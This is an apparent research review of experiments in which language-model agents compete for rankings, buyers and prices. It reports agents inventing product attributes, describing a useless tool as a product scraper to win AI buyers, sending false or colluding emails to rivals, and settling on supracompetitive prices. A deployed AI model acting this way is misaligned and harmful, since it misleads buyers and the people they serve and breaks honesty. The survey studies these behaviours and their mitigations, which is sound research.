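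The agents reduced the variety of the documents more than students had in a similar contest, even though they were instructed not to copy. The choice of language model also affected the contest more than the choice of ranker did. The loss of variety seems to contradict the finding that AI tools made students' documents more varied, but the set-ups differed. Each student wrote their own prompts, while all the agents in a LEMSS contest used the same model and, apart from their characters, the same kind of prompt. Mordo and colleagues' agents also had 30 rounds to converge, while the students with AI tools had ten.

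*RLRF*, which trained agents on ranking results, used the same simulator for its experiments. For each query, the researchers took the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked versions of a document and trained the model to prefer writing like the first. Some versions came from a model that wrote several variants of a document without competitors. Others came from full contests on 450 queries, so those training examples also reflected how rivals had responded.

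Five agents then competed for each of 50 new queries over 30 rounds, so an agent would win 20% of rounds by chance. The best agent, which had learned from full contests, won 60% against untrained agents running on other models, the strongest of which won 11%. It won 75% against untrained copies of its own model. The version that had learned from isolated variants won only 29% against agents on other models. Most of the advantage therefore came from learning how competitors behave rather than what ranks well. Training didn't always help, though. A trained agent based on Llama 3.1 won 24% of rounds against agents on other models, the same share as its best untrained rival.

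The advantage also depended on which ranker's data the agent was trained on. An agent trained on data from one ranker won 27% to 29% of rounds under three other rankers, while an agent trained on data from a different ranker won 44% to 58%.

The results are fairly encouraging for readers. In the first round, the trained agent's documents were significantly more relevant to the query than its rivals'. By round 30 the gap had narrowed, because the untrained agents had improved as they competed. Searchers ended up with documents that were more relevant but also more alike. The trained agent stayed closer to the original document than its rivals in most rounds, so it didn't win by distorting the text more than they did. For both kinds of agent, more than half of the sentences in their documents still followed from the original in the first four rounds.

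Searchers may get a less relevant top result when people and language models compete in the same rankings. Nachimovsky and colleagues tested rankers on documents from the student contests, using a scale on which 100 means that the top result is always as relevant as any available. Rankers built on language models scored 92.8 when all the documents came from people, 91.3 when all came from language models, and 89.8 on a mixture. Part of this drop may be due to the number of documents, because the mixed sets contained all five for a query, while the human sets contained only two or three and so gave the ranker fewer chances to pick the wrong one.

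### Twenty rounds of rewriting

A page about waterproof boots can be relevant to a search for them and still be inaccurate. Gao and colleagues measured quality separately from relevance in *CHASE*, the simulation in which lower-ranked documents adopt the measurable traits of the winners. They took 20 queries in each of the six areas that Puerto and colleagues had used, with five to ten documents per query, and ran the simulation five times. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked the documents, GPT-5.4-mini rewrote them, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness. The three models come from different developers, so the judge could not favour writing by its own model family.

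The link to quality in the table is the correlation, calculated each round, between how closely a document matched the winners' average on the five selected features and the score the judge gave it. It would be 1 if documents that resembled the winners more always scored higher, and 0 if resemblance and quality were unrelated. Similarity measures how close in meaning documents that answer the same query are, and identical documents would score 1. Each cell gives the value at the start and after 20 rounds.

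| Area | Link to quality | Average quality (1 to 5) | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 → 0.063 | 3.51 → 3.62 | 0.731 → 0.720 |
| Video games | 0.129 → 0.062 | 2.27 → 2.23 | 0.334 → 0.348 |
| Books | 0.022 → 0.004 | 3.02 → 2.84 | 0.406 → 0.419 |
| Web questions | 0.202 → 0.095 | 2.91 → 2.83 | 0.513 → 0.517 |
| News | 0.164 → 0.060 | 2.20 → 2.19 | 0.517 → 0.524 |
| Debates | 0.104 → 0.039 | 3.03 → 3.03 | 0.626 → 0.628 |

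The link weakened in all six areas, by 0.068 on average, but it was already weak at the start and hardly existed in books. The decline was also uneven. In retail, the link almost disappeared after five rounds and then partly recovered. In news, it was 0.191 after 15 rounds, higher than at the start, and fell to 0.060 only at the last measurement, so news would have been an exception if the simulation had ended five rounds earlier.

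Rewriting towards random targets weakened the link less, if at all. This comparison is least convincing for debates, where the link under random targets started at only 0.009, so it had almost no room to fall. In news, the link under random targets started at 0.221 and fell by 0.036, compared with a fall of 0.104 when documents were rewritten towards the winners.

Average quality fell in every area except retail, but always by less than 0.2 points on the five-point scale. Documents didn't become much more alike, even though they all had the same rewriter and the same targets, which should have made them more similar.

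The result probably differs from LEMSS partly because the LEMSS agents read their rivals' text, while the rewriter in *CHASE* received only numerical targets and was told to keep the facts. The similarity measure may also miss part of the change because it compares meaning, and would hardly change if every page adopted the same headings and bullet points.

Under these instructions, a document can acquire the traits of a good source without becoming one. The rewriter was told to mention more years by including recent dates "to signal freshness", and to raise the density of quotations by quoting experts, though another rule forbade it to invent quotations. Gao and colleagues had a fourth model compare 3,472 rewrites with their previous versions. It found fabrication in 3.4% of the rewrites, and the share that passed every check did not decline over time. But a document that never wins is rewritten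 five or six times in twenty rounds. If the errors are independent, about 18% of such documents would acquire at least one invented detail.

Three people also scored a sample of 60 documents, and their scores correlated at 0.58 with the judge's. That is good enough for averages over many documents, but most of the differences in the table are small enough that they could be wrong.

The ranker in *CHASE* never changes, whereas real platforms revise their rules when creators learn to exploit them, as YouTube did when it replaced clicks with watch time. A platform that noticed the link between ranking and quality weakening could stop rewarding the traits that creators had copied. That might restore the link, or it might only give creators new traits to copy.

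The creators in Gao and colleagues' simulation also respond to the latest winners without considering what their rivals will do next, and they see much more clearly what wins than a real publisher would. The agents in *RLRF* gained most of their advantage from learning to compete with rivals who adapt, so a population of such agents might behave quite differently from the simulated creators. When several trained *RLRF* agents competed, their documents became more alike, but the researchers did not track the documents' accuracy or usefulness over time.

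## Does competing for an audience make language models deceive?

Gao and colleagues instructed their rewriter to keep the facts, and fewer than one in 25 of its rewrites contained anything made up. A seller's agent may have no such instruction, or may have one that makes it harder to win. If every boot on the page is waterproof, the easiest way for a shop to stand out is to say its boots are also lined with wool, even if they aren't.

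A false claim can be an honest mistake. To call it deception, researchers have to compare the claim with what the agent knew when it wrote it, and some experiments allow this comparison better than others.

### Training on an audience's approval

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Every prompt included an instruction to stay faithful to the source. GPT-4o-mini simulated the audience by playing 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*.

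For each source text, the model wrote two messages, and each character picked one and explained why. El and Zou then trained the model in one of two ways. Rejection fine-tuning makes the message that the majority preferred, and the reasoning behind it, more probable. Text feedback does the same but also trains the model to predict what the characters said about the two messages:

loss = −log P(preferred message, given the source) − sum over the 20 characters of log P(character's comments, given the source and both messages)

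Training lowers the loss, so the model learns what the audience liked as well as which message won.

The trained model then competed with its untrained self on 1,024 new source texts per task. The gain is the number of percentage points by which its win rate exceeded 50%, which would be a tie. GPT-4o checked the messages for several kinds of harm. In sales it looked for misrepresentation, such as a pitch that gave a watch case "soft and flexible silicone material" when the product description didn't mention silicone. In the other two tasks, El and Zou counted a message as disinformation if it contained any number missing from the source. One post put the death toll of a bombing at 80 when the article said at least 78.

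For two of the three tasks, the paper's abstract pairs gains and harms that come from different models or training methods. For example, it lists a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure is for Llama after rejection fine-tuning and the deception figure is for Llama after text feedback. The table shows each model's gains and harms after text feedback, which on average won slightly more often than rejection fine-tuning.

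| Task | Model | Gain in win rate (points) | Harm | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
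| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The harm rose in five of the six rows, but usually only slightly and from a low level. The clearest case is Qwen on social media, where posts with invented numbers rose from about 17 in 1,024 to 49. Llama's posts became both more accurate and more popular. Both models also used more populist language and encouraged unsafe behaviour more, though neither of these is deception.

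Most of the gain in win rate probably came from something other than false claims, perhaps a livelier style. After training, GPT-4o flagged false claims in 2.6% of Llama's sales pitches. If all of these pitches had won their comparisons, instead of the usual half, they would have added 1.3 points to the win rate, out of a gain of 5.9. For Qwen's posts, the same calculation gives 2.4 points out of 7.5. This conclusion might not hold if GPT-4o missed a great many false claims.

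Training can add false claims without improving the win rate. After rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's rate of misrepresentation in sales rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, while its win rate stayed within 0.1 percentage points of 50%. El and Zou didn't train a comparison model on randomly chosen messages, which would have shown how much of the harm comes from fine-tuning itself and how much from the audience's preferences.

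They repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. The trained models again won more often, but the harms were more mixed. Misrepresentation in sales rose by an average of 18%, invented numbers in campaign speeches didn't change on average, and invented numbers in social media posts fell in three of the four combinations of model and method. The exception was again Qwen with text feedback, where the rate rose from 2.70% to 4.79%.

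El and Zou also tested the sales pitches on people. They recruited participants online, showed them pairs of pitches for 49 products, and kept the answers of the 38 who passed the attention checks. The participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, compared with 55.9% in the simulation. The statistical test treats these choices as independent, but each person made about 24 of them, so it somewhat overstates the certainty. The participants saw only the two pitches and had no way to penalize a false one. The result is good evidence that people share the simulated audience's taste in sales pitches, but not much evidence about whether they reward lies.

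The opponent in all these contests was a fixed model that did not adapt to the new pitches. In a real market, rivals would read those pitches and change their own.

### Ten tools and twenty rounds

In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied sellers that do respond to each other, and used real products whose quality they could measure. The products are data tools, programs that fetch facts such as an item's price on Amazon or an Instagram account's follower count. An AI agent that needs such a fact has to choose a tool by reading the vendors' descriptions.

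The researchers took ten Amazon tools and ten Instagram tools from the Apify store, where vendors sell such programs. They ran every tool on thirty products or accounts and recorded which of twelve fields it returned, such as price, rating or bestseller rank. This gave 360 questions for each platform, along with a record of which tools could answer each one. The best Amazon tool answered 92% of the questions and four tools answered none. A buyer choosing at random would succeed 28% of the time, and a buyer who always picked a working tool when there was one would succeed 98% of the time.

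Each tool had a seller agent. Before every round, the agent saw its tool's original description, one real output record, all the current descriptions and the number of times buyers had chosen each tool. Its instructions gave it one goal, to be selected more often in the next round, and didn't mention honesty or exaggeration. It could then rewrite its description in up to 300 characters. A buyer agent read the ten descriptions in random order and picked a tool for each of the 360 questions. Combining five seller models, two buyer agents (Claude Code from Anthropic and Codex from OpenAI) and two platforms gave 20 markets, each lasting 20 rounds.

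Tang and colleagues checked the fields that each description promised. A promised field is an *unsupported claim* if it is missing from the output record that the seller had seen, and an *overclaimed field* if the tool returned it for fewer than 15 of the 30 targets. Suppose a tool's sample record includes a bestseller rank, but the tool finds a rank for only five products. A seller that advertises the rank is overclaiming, but the record it saw supports the claim. Unsupported claims therefore measure honesty, while overclaimed fields measure accuracy.

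In all 20 markets, the descriptions ended up promising more fields than the vendors' originals did. The table shows averages over the last five rounds of the Amazon markets in which Codex was the buyer. The original descriptions averaged about 0.5 unsupported claims and 0.4 overclaimed fields each, and Codex succeeded on 89% of the questions when it used them.

| Seller model | Unsupported claims per description | Overclaimed fields per description | Choices won by the best tool | Choices of the first tool listed | Buyer's success |
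|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 53% | 16% | 91% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.7 | 1.1 | 8% | 12% | 83% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 41% | 20% | 89% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.6 | 1.3 | 21% | 15% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.9 | 6.2 | 11% | 79% | 29% |

With the first four models, the exaggeration was mild. Unsupported claims stayed close to the level in the vendors' original descriptions, and most of the new inaccuracies involved fields that were in the sample record but that the tool usually failed to return. Buyers were hardly harmed. Their success rate was higher at the end than at the start in eleven of the sixteen markets with these sellers, because a description that names the tool's fields is easier to use than a vague one. The best tool still often lost customers. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the descriptions, Codex chose the best Amazon tool only 8% of the time, but the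 tools it chose instead could answer most of the questions.

Gemini 3.8 Flash sellers promised about twice as many fields as their evidence supported. Like the losers in earlier ranking contests, they also copied the most popular descriptions, until six of the ten tools in one Amazon round opened with the same sentence. Buyers could no longer tell the tools apart and mostly took whichever came first, a habit of AI buyers that other research has studied. Success on Amazon fell from about 89% to 30%, roughly what random choice would achieve, and on Instagram from 77% to 40%.

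One of the Amazon tools is a database of sellers' contact details, which can't answer any of the 360 questions. Its original description was accurate, and no buyer chose it. By the fourth round, its Gemini agent was calling it a product and seller scraper that returned titles, prices and ratings, and Claude Code chose it ten times. Twice the agent went back to describing a contact database, and both times Claude Code stopped choosing the tool until the agent copied the product scrapers again. At its peak, the tool was chosen 53 times in a single round. With the other four seller models and the same buyer, it ended up with an accurate description and no customers. Claude Opus 5's description began by saying that the tool covered sellers and suppliers, "not products".

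The measurements are fairly solid. Gemini 3.8 Flash itself identified the promised fields in each description, but Claude Opus 5 agreed with 97% to 99% of its decisions in a random sample. The researchers also ran one of the four Gemini markets three times, and buyer success collapsed every time. But the buyers had unusually little information. They saw no ratings, prices, vendor names or usage figures, and they started each question with no memory of the last. In a real store, a tool that never worked would soon get bad reviews.

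### Why claims stop meaning anything

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener can't check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analyzed such statements in 1982. Cheap talk can be informative when the speaker and the listener want similar things, but a seller wants buyers to choose its product, whatever that product is.

Suppose half of all boots are waterproof. Every seller of waterproof boots says so, and a share *b* of the other sellers says so too. Then

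chance that boots advertised as waterproof really are = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5*b*) = 1 / (1 + *b*)

The chance is 100% if nobody lies and 67% if half of the other sellers do. If they all lie, it's 50%, the same as if nobody had said anything.

The damage can go further when buyers decide what to pay. Suppose waterproof boots cost $90 to make and are worth $120 to a buyer, while leaky ones cost $30 and are worth $50. If half the boots are waterproof but every seller says "waterproof", a buyer expects a value of 0.5 × 120 + 0.5 × 50 = $85 and won't pay more than that. This is less than waterproof boots cost to make, so their sellers leave. Buyers then realize that the remaining boots leak and pay at most $50. The market loses the $30 of value that each sale of waterproof boots would have created. George Akerlof described this process in 1970 using the example of used cars, and economists call the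 result a market for lemons, after the American slang for a bad car.

Tang and colleagues fixed the price of their tools, so good tools couldn't leave the market in this way. They lost their customers instead, and the most capable tool was chosen less than a fifth of the time when Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the descriptions. But the theory predicts this outcome for all five seller models, because they had the same incentive, and it occurred with only one of them.

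*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4o play ten sellers and ten buyers over ten rounds. GPT-4o also deceived much less than the theory predicts. The payoffs per item were as follows.

| What the seller does | Cost | Price | Value to the buyer | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells high quality honestly | $4 | $8 | $12 | $4 | $4 |
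| Sells low quality honestly | $2 | $3 | $4 | $1 | $1 |
| Sells low quality as high | $2 | $8 | $4 | $6 | −$4 |

Buyers could rate sellers but couldn't see a product's quality before buying it. Sellers had instructions to maximize profit and permission to advertise any quality they liked. Buyers had enough money to buy everything on offer, and they did, so bad ratings never reduced a seller's sales. Cheating every time would have been the most profitable strategy, but an average of 46 out of 357 sales, or about 13%, were deceptive.

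Every item sold, so no seller could take a customer from another. Opportunity was therefore enough to produce some deception without real rivalry. The sellers may not have known that they weren't competing, because they were warned in their instructions that buyers had limited budgets and might not buy everything. The number of deceptive sales varied widely between the five runs, with a standard deviation of 21.5.

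In a second version, sellers could back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit, which went to the buyer if the claim was false. If buyers challenge false claims with probability *p*, cheating on a backed claim earns 6 − 8*p* dollars, which is less than the $4 from an honest sale once *p* is above one quarter. Deceptive sales fell to 14 out of 462. Buyers gained nearly twice as much as before, and the sellers' total profit rose by about a third. Lei and colleagues also sent the sellers messages about a price war, rising platform fees or personal debt. With ratings alone, there were between 7 and 10 deceptive sales per run, whichever pressure the messages described. With deposits, cheating stayed at about that level only under the price war.

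### Asking for honesty

Tang and colleagues repeated some Amazon markets for ten rounds after adding a sentence to the sellers' instructions that told them to describe only what the tool returns. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, this cut unsupported claims from 3.9 to 0.8 per description and raised buyer success from 41% to 94%. Another version replaced the original goal with a statement that the seller's revenue depended entirely on being selected. In that version, Gemini's unsupported claims rose from 3.9 to 5.4 per description and buyer success fell from 41% to 30%. Neither change had much effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, which made 0.5 to 0.6 unsupported claims per description throughout.

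Telling agents to be honest doesn't always work. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built simulated markets from the real catalogs of 3,350 brands. Each merchant agent saw some of its product's true attributes and its rivals' listings, then wrote its own listing. The researchers counted an added attribute as a fabrication if the product's full record didn't support it, so a guess that happened to be right didn't count. When they told the agents to be honest but also pressured them to compete, 63% to 80% of the added attributes were fabrications, depending on the model.

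The researchers tried six ways of asking for honesty, including a polite request, a strict order, an appeal to ethics and a checklist. Only a warning about how lying would damage the merchant's reputation made much difference, and only for two of the four models. When the agents were ordered to win, the warning lowered the fabrication rate to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the rate was still 72% for Llama 3.3 and 81% for Gemma 3. Without any honesty instruction, the rates ranged from 82% to 99%.

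Several differences could explain why a sentence worked in one study and not in the other. Yang and colleagues used older models and gave them conflicting orders, while Tang and colleagues never combined the request for accuracy with the statement about revenue. The tool sellers could also check their claims against a complete sample record, whereas the merchants saw only some of the facts about their products and could fill the gaps with guesses.

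Yang and colleagues then penalized lying by having their simulated platform lower a merchant's rating when it drew too many complaints. Merchants with lower ratings sold less. This penalty alone barely changed the amount of fabrication. Fabrication fell sharply only when the researchers also inserted a short note after a merchant's rating dropped, suggesting that it reconsider what it had been doing. The note didn't mention honesty or fabrication. When the agents kept the lesson in memory, the fabrication rate fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two open-weight models, Gemma and Llama, and by 17 and 34 points for the two closed ones. A neutral note inserted at the same moments had no effect.

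These agents kept lying even after it began to reduce their sales, until something prompted them to ask why they were losing customers. An agent that lied only to increase its sales should have stopped once lying reduced them. Much of the fabrication therefore seems to come from a habit of writing attractive copy, with little calculation involved.

### What competitors tell each other

In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation run by the company Andon Labs, agents compete for the same customers. Usually four agents each manage a vending machine business at the same location for a simulated year. They keep their own profits but can exchange emails, goods and money. Their instructions are to run a profitable business, with no guidance on how to behave.

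*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) classified 2,583 of these emails, from 20 runs and 13 models. It counted 12.6% as misaligned, meaning they contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt at collusion. About 65% of the misaligned emails made false claims, most often about payments or deliveries that the simulation's records contradicted, and about a fifth concerned collusion, mainly over prices. The true rate may be higher, because the language model that did the initial sorting found only four of the seven misaligned emails in a sample of 50 that one of the researchers labelled by hand.

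It's hard to say how many of the false claims were lies. Li and colleagues had summaries of the agents' reasoning for 131 emails with false claims, and their main classifier found no explicit intention to deceive in any of them. Two other language models that repeated the analysis found it in only a few. Yet in 69 emails that had looked acceptable, the reasoning showed that the agent knew it was misrepresenting something. Some of the false claims may just have been careless. An agent could have checked any of the 137 false claims about payments against its bank records, and in 73% of these cases it had looked at those records within the previous simulated day.

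An agent was more likely to send a misaligned email if one of the last five emails from the same competitor had been misaligned. The odds were 1.65 times as high, which would raise a 10% chance of sending such an email to about 15.5%. Part of this increase could reflect circumstances that affected both agents at once. When each agent is compared only with itself, the effect remains but the odds ratio falls to 1.42.

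Agents that were low on stock also sent more misaligned emails, although this result was weaker when other models classified the emails. Misaligned emails became less common as the year went on. The researchers had expected the opposite, because an agent near the end of the game has less to lose from a damaged relationship.

Stronger models were neither more nor less honest. Li and colleagues ranked twelve of the models by the profit each made running a vending business alone, and this rank had almost no correlation (−0.07) with the rate of misaligned emails. The rates ranged from 3.5% to 38.1%, though some models sent only a few dozen emails. They varied much more among models from the same company than between company averages.

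The agents sent these emails to competitors, not customers, so the emails show how rivals treat each other rather than how they win an audience. The study also had no version in which the agents exchanged emails without competing, so it can't show that competition caused the false claims.

### Competition or the model's own character?

Yang and colleagues provide the best evidence that competition itself matters. They varied how many products several merchants sold in direct competition. Fabrication was negligible when a merchant's product was distinctive and rose sharply when rivals offered nearly the same thing. A merchant whose product has the same true attributes as its rivals' can stand out only by inventing more, and language-model buyers preferred a listing with invented features to an honest one in at least 80% of choices.

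But the differences between models are larger than most of the effects of changing the pressure. In Tang and colleagues' markets, every seller had the same goal, information and incentive, yet Gemini 3.8 Flash made at least seven times as many unsupported claims as the next model. Adding pressure raised Gemini's count by about 40% and left GPT-5.6 Sol's unchanged. The strength of the reaction to competition thus seems to depend on the model together with the software around it, because each model ran in its own company's agent program.

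On present evidence, deception depends more on which model is used than on competition. This finding may partly reflect the fact that researchers have compared many models but few levels of competition. A more direct test would give the same seller agents the same goal twice, once with their tool alone in the store and once with nine rival tools.

If the model matters this much, it makes sense to test models before they start selling. Tang and colleagues point out that most honesty tests check what a model tells the person it's talking to. A seller agent can be truthful with its owner and still mislead buyers it never deals with and the people those buyers work for. They propose giving a model accurate information about a product and a reason to exaggerate, with no mention of honesty in the instructions, and then counting the claims that contradict the information.

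The owner writes the agent's instructions and could have asked for accuracy, which is a reason to hold the owner responsible, but the owner may not know what the agent has written. El and Zou note that US law bans deceptive commercial practices, so a shop whose agent invents a silicone case could break the law without anyone there deciding to lie.

An owner who knows that their agent misdescribes the product may not mind. The contact database won customers only when its agent described it as something else, so a vendor with a poor tool who looked only at sales would have preferred Gemini 3.8 Flash to the other four models. Competition could increase deception by leading owners to choose models that deceive, even if it never changed how any model behaves. All ten sellers in each of Tang and colleagues' markets ran on the same model, so the experiment doesn't show how much one seller would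 gain by exaggerating when the others were restrained, or whether the others would copy it.

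## When do competing algorithms collude instead of fighting?

An agent can try to take customers from its rivals by exaggerating or by undercutting their prices. In many experiments, however, pricing agents learn not to undercut each other, and buyers pay more.

### What high prices are worth

Suppose two shops sell bootlaces that cost them $1 a pair. The laces differ slightly, so a shop that charges a little more than its rival keeps some of its customers. Most of the experiments below use the same formula for demand:

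share of customers who buy from shop 1 = exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, and the final 1 stands for people who buy nothing. With 100 potential customers per round, the profits are roughly as follows.

| Prices | Shop's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 | $22 | $22 |
| Both charge $1.92 | $34 | $34 |
| Shop cuts to $1.67, rival stays at $1.92 | $41 | $20 |

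The Nash equilibrium of a single round is for both shops to charge $1.47. A monopolist that owned both shops would charge $1.92. Researchers place an outcome between the two with a profit-gain index:

index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If each shop earns $30, the index is (30 − 22) / (34 − 22), or about 0.67. A score of 0 means competitive profits and 1 means monopoly profits, but a low score can also mean that prices are too high. If both shops charged $3, most customers would buy nothing, each shop would earn less than $4, and the index would be about −1.5.

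A shop that cuts its price from $1.92 gains $7 in that round. If the rival answers with the competitive price for one round, the shop loses $12. Even brief retaliation can therefore make a price cut unprofitable, as long as the shop expects it.

### How Q-learning programs came to retaliate

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let Q-learning programs compete in this market. Each program could charge one of 15 prices, and it treated the pair of prices from the last round as its situation. That makes 225 situations and 3,375 combinations of situation and price, each with its own estimate of future profit. After every round the program updated one of them:

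new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit this round + 0.95 × best estimate in the new situation)

At first the programs mostly picked prices at random. A program couldn't learn to avoid retaliation at this stage, because a rival that picks prices at random doesn't retaliate. As random choices became rarer, each program increasingly faced a rival whose price depended on the previous round, and the programs' estimates began to reflect that dependence.

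Suppose both programs have reached $1.92. Staying there forever is worth 34 / (1 − 0.95), or $680. Suppose also that after a price cut, both charge $1.47 for two rounds and then return to $1.92. The situation just after a cut is then worth

22 + 0.95 × (22 + 0.95 × 680) ≈ $657

so cutting the price is worth 41 + 0.95 × 657, or about $665. This is less than $680, and the program keeps its price high. It has no concept of punishment, only a lower number in one part of its table.

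Calvano and colleagues' programs behaved much like this. They consistently learned to charge prices above the competitive level without communicating. After a price cut, prices stayed low for a limited time, then gradually returned to a high level. The result also held when costs or demand differed between sellers and when the number of sellers changed.

### Doubts about the early experiments

The programs took a long time to learn. Trying each of the 3,375 combinations twenty times takes more than 60,000 rounds, even if the program always chooses at random. *Algorithmic Collusion: Insights from Deep Learning* estimates that learning would take more than three years if a seller changed its price 30 times an hour, the fastest rate that Amazon's interface allowed in 2020. Few shops would let a program experiment with their prices for that long, and costs and customers would change in the meantime.

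The programs were also identical. Some economists doubted that they had learned to collude, because prices can also stay high when programs stop experimenting before they discover that undercutting pays. Other research found that prices depend on whether a program learns only from the price it charged or also works out what other prices would have earned. Calvano and colleagues reply in *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine and Spurious* that programs that experiment at random do learn genuinely collusive strategies. The learned response to a price cut supports this view, since a program that had merely stopped experimenting too early would have no particular reason to answer a cut and then return to the old price.

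Still, many learning programs do compete. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard learning algorithms in every combination, in a harsher market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings ended near the competitive price. The clearest exception was UCB, an algorithm that favours options it has tried less often. Two copies of it stayed close to the highest permitted price. Q-learning wasn't among the seven, so this doesn't contradict Calvano and colleagues, but it suggests that their result depends on the algorithm and the market.

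### Language models need no training period

A language model has been trained on text about price wars before it sets its first price. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested pairs of GPT-4 agents in the market described above for 300 rounds. In each round, an agent received up to 100 rounds of both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits, plus the notes it had written for itself, and then set a price. It wasn't told the demand formula or that its rival was also software. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

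Both versions of the instructions told the agents to maximize long-run profit and to explore different strategies. The first added that the agent should not "take actions which undermine profitability". The second encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Fish and colleagues ran each version 21 times. Prices were above the competitive level under both, but much higher under the first, where total profits came close to the monopoly level and some prices went above it. When asked, agents with the first version also knew that lower prices sell more, so missing information doesn't explain the difference.

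One possible reason is that some agents' notes warn against starting a price war, and agents with the first version of the instructions wrote more of these warnings. To test whether the warnings affect prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations to early rounds, replaced an agent's notes with a warning of this kind, and let it choose again. The warning raised prices by about four cents on a product that costs $1 to make, which is only about 5% of the gap between cost and the monopoly price. Only 239 of the more than 88,000 sentences in the notes mentioned price wars.

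GPT-4 is an old model, but Fish and colleagues report similar results with GPT-5.2. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect. With the first version of the instructions, average prices were above the competitive level in 76% of runs but above the monopoly level in only about 5%. With the second, the mean price was below the competitive level, whereas GPT-4 had colluded under both versions.

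### What the agent gets to see

An owner whose instructions are harmless may still encourage collusion through how the software presents the market to the agent. Bichler and colleagues compared two designs in the market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. In the first, the agent reads the raw record, including its rival's prices, and sets a single price every round. In the second, the agent reads a summary of its own results every 25 or 50 rounds and assigns a probability to each possible price. A program then draws prices from those probabilities until the next summary.

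Two agents of the first kind kept prices high, leaving customers with 15% of the gains from trade. With two agents of the second kind, prices fell quickly towards the competitive level and customers kept 95%.

The designs differ in several ways, so Bichler and colleagues returned to the bootlace type of market and changed one feature at a time. Letting the first agent choose probabilities instead of a single price left prices near the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's prices, or replacing the raw record with a summary, roughly halved the rise above the competitive price, and doing both reduced it further. With the second design in full, prices rose only 13% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. They ran each variant only five times, and the results varied widely, so the sizes of these effects are rough.

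The agents' notes changed in the same way. With raw records and visible rival prices, the agents discussed how the rival might respond in at least 96% of their notes. With summaries and hidden prices, the agents saw only their own sales, so they could hardly plan around a rival's reaction. They discussed it in at most 6% of their notes, and the rest were about which prices had made money.

Hiding rival prices from only one seller isn't enough to prevent high prices, however. When Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that saw everything with one that saw only its own results, the first repeatedly returned to a high price. The second learned that high prices sold well and raised its own, staying slightly below the first and taking 71% of the profit in the last 100 rounds. This was a single run, but it shows how an agent can benefit from a rival's high prices without seeing them.

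The competitive design can also be profitable. Against four standard learning algorithms, it earned 71% to 72% of the combined profit over 2,000 rounds, mostly by undercutting them while they were still experimenting. Sellers therefore have a reason to adopt language models even where prices stay low, and their choice of design may determine what customers pay later.

### When the sellers differ

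Competing sellers are unlikely to buy identical software. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested several differences between agents in the bootlace type of market, using a small open-weight DeepSeek model. Two patient agents, which valued next round's dollar at 95 cents, settled at $1.80, or 22% above the competitive price. When one of the two placed no value on later rounds, prices were 10% above the competitive level. When one couldn't see its rival's past prices, they were 7% above it.

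A short calculation explains why sight matters. Suppose a shop's rival notices a price cut with probability ρ, and both then charge the competitive price forever. If *d* is again the value a seller puts on next round's dollar, high prices last when

d ≥ (gain from cutting) / (gain from cutting + ρ × loss per round of punishment)

In the bootlace market, the gain is $7 and the loss is $12 a round. If the rival always notices, *d* has to be at least 0.37. If it notices half the time, the threshold rises to 0.54.

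Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program also prevented prices from settling. After 1,000 rounds, prices were 2% above the competitive level if the Q-learning program had stopped learning and 8% above it if the program was still adjusting. Pairing two language models of different sizes, however, had little effect on prices.

Keppo and colleagues also varied the number of sellers and concluded that collusion breaks down with five. But they compared every market with the competitive price for two sellers, and the competitive price falls as more sellers join. The table instead uses the competitive and monopoly prices that the demand formula gives for each number of sellers.

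| Sellers | Average price reached | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Rise above competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | $1.92 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | $2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | $2.05 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | $2.10 | 15% |

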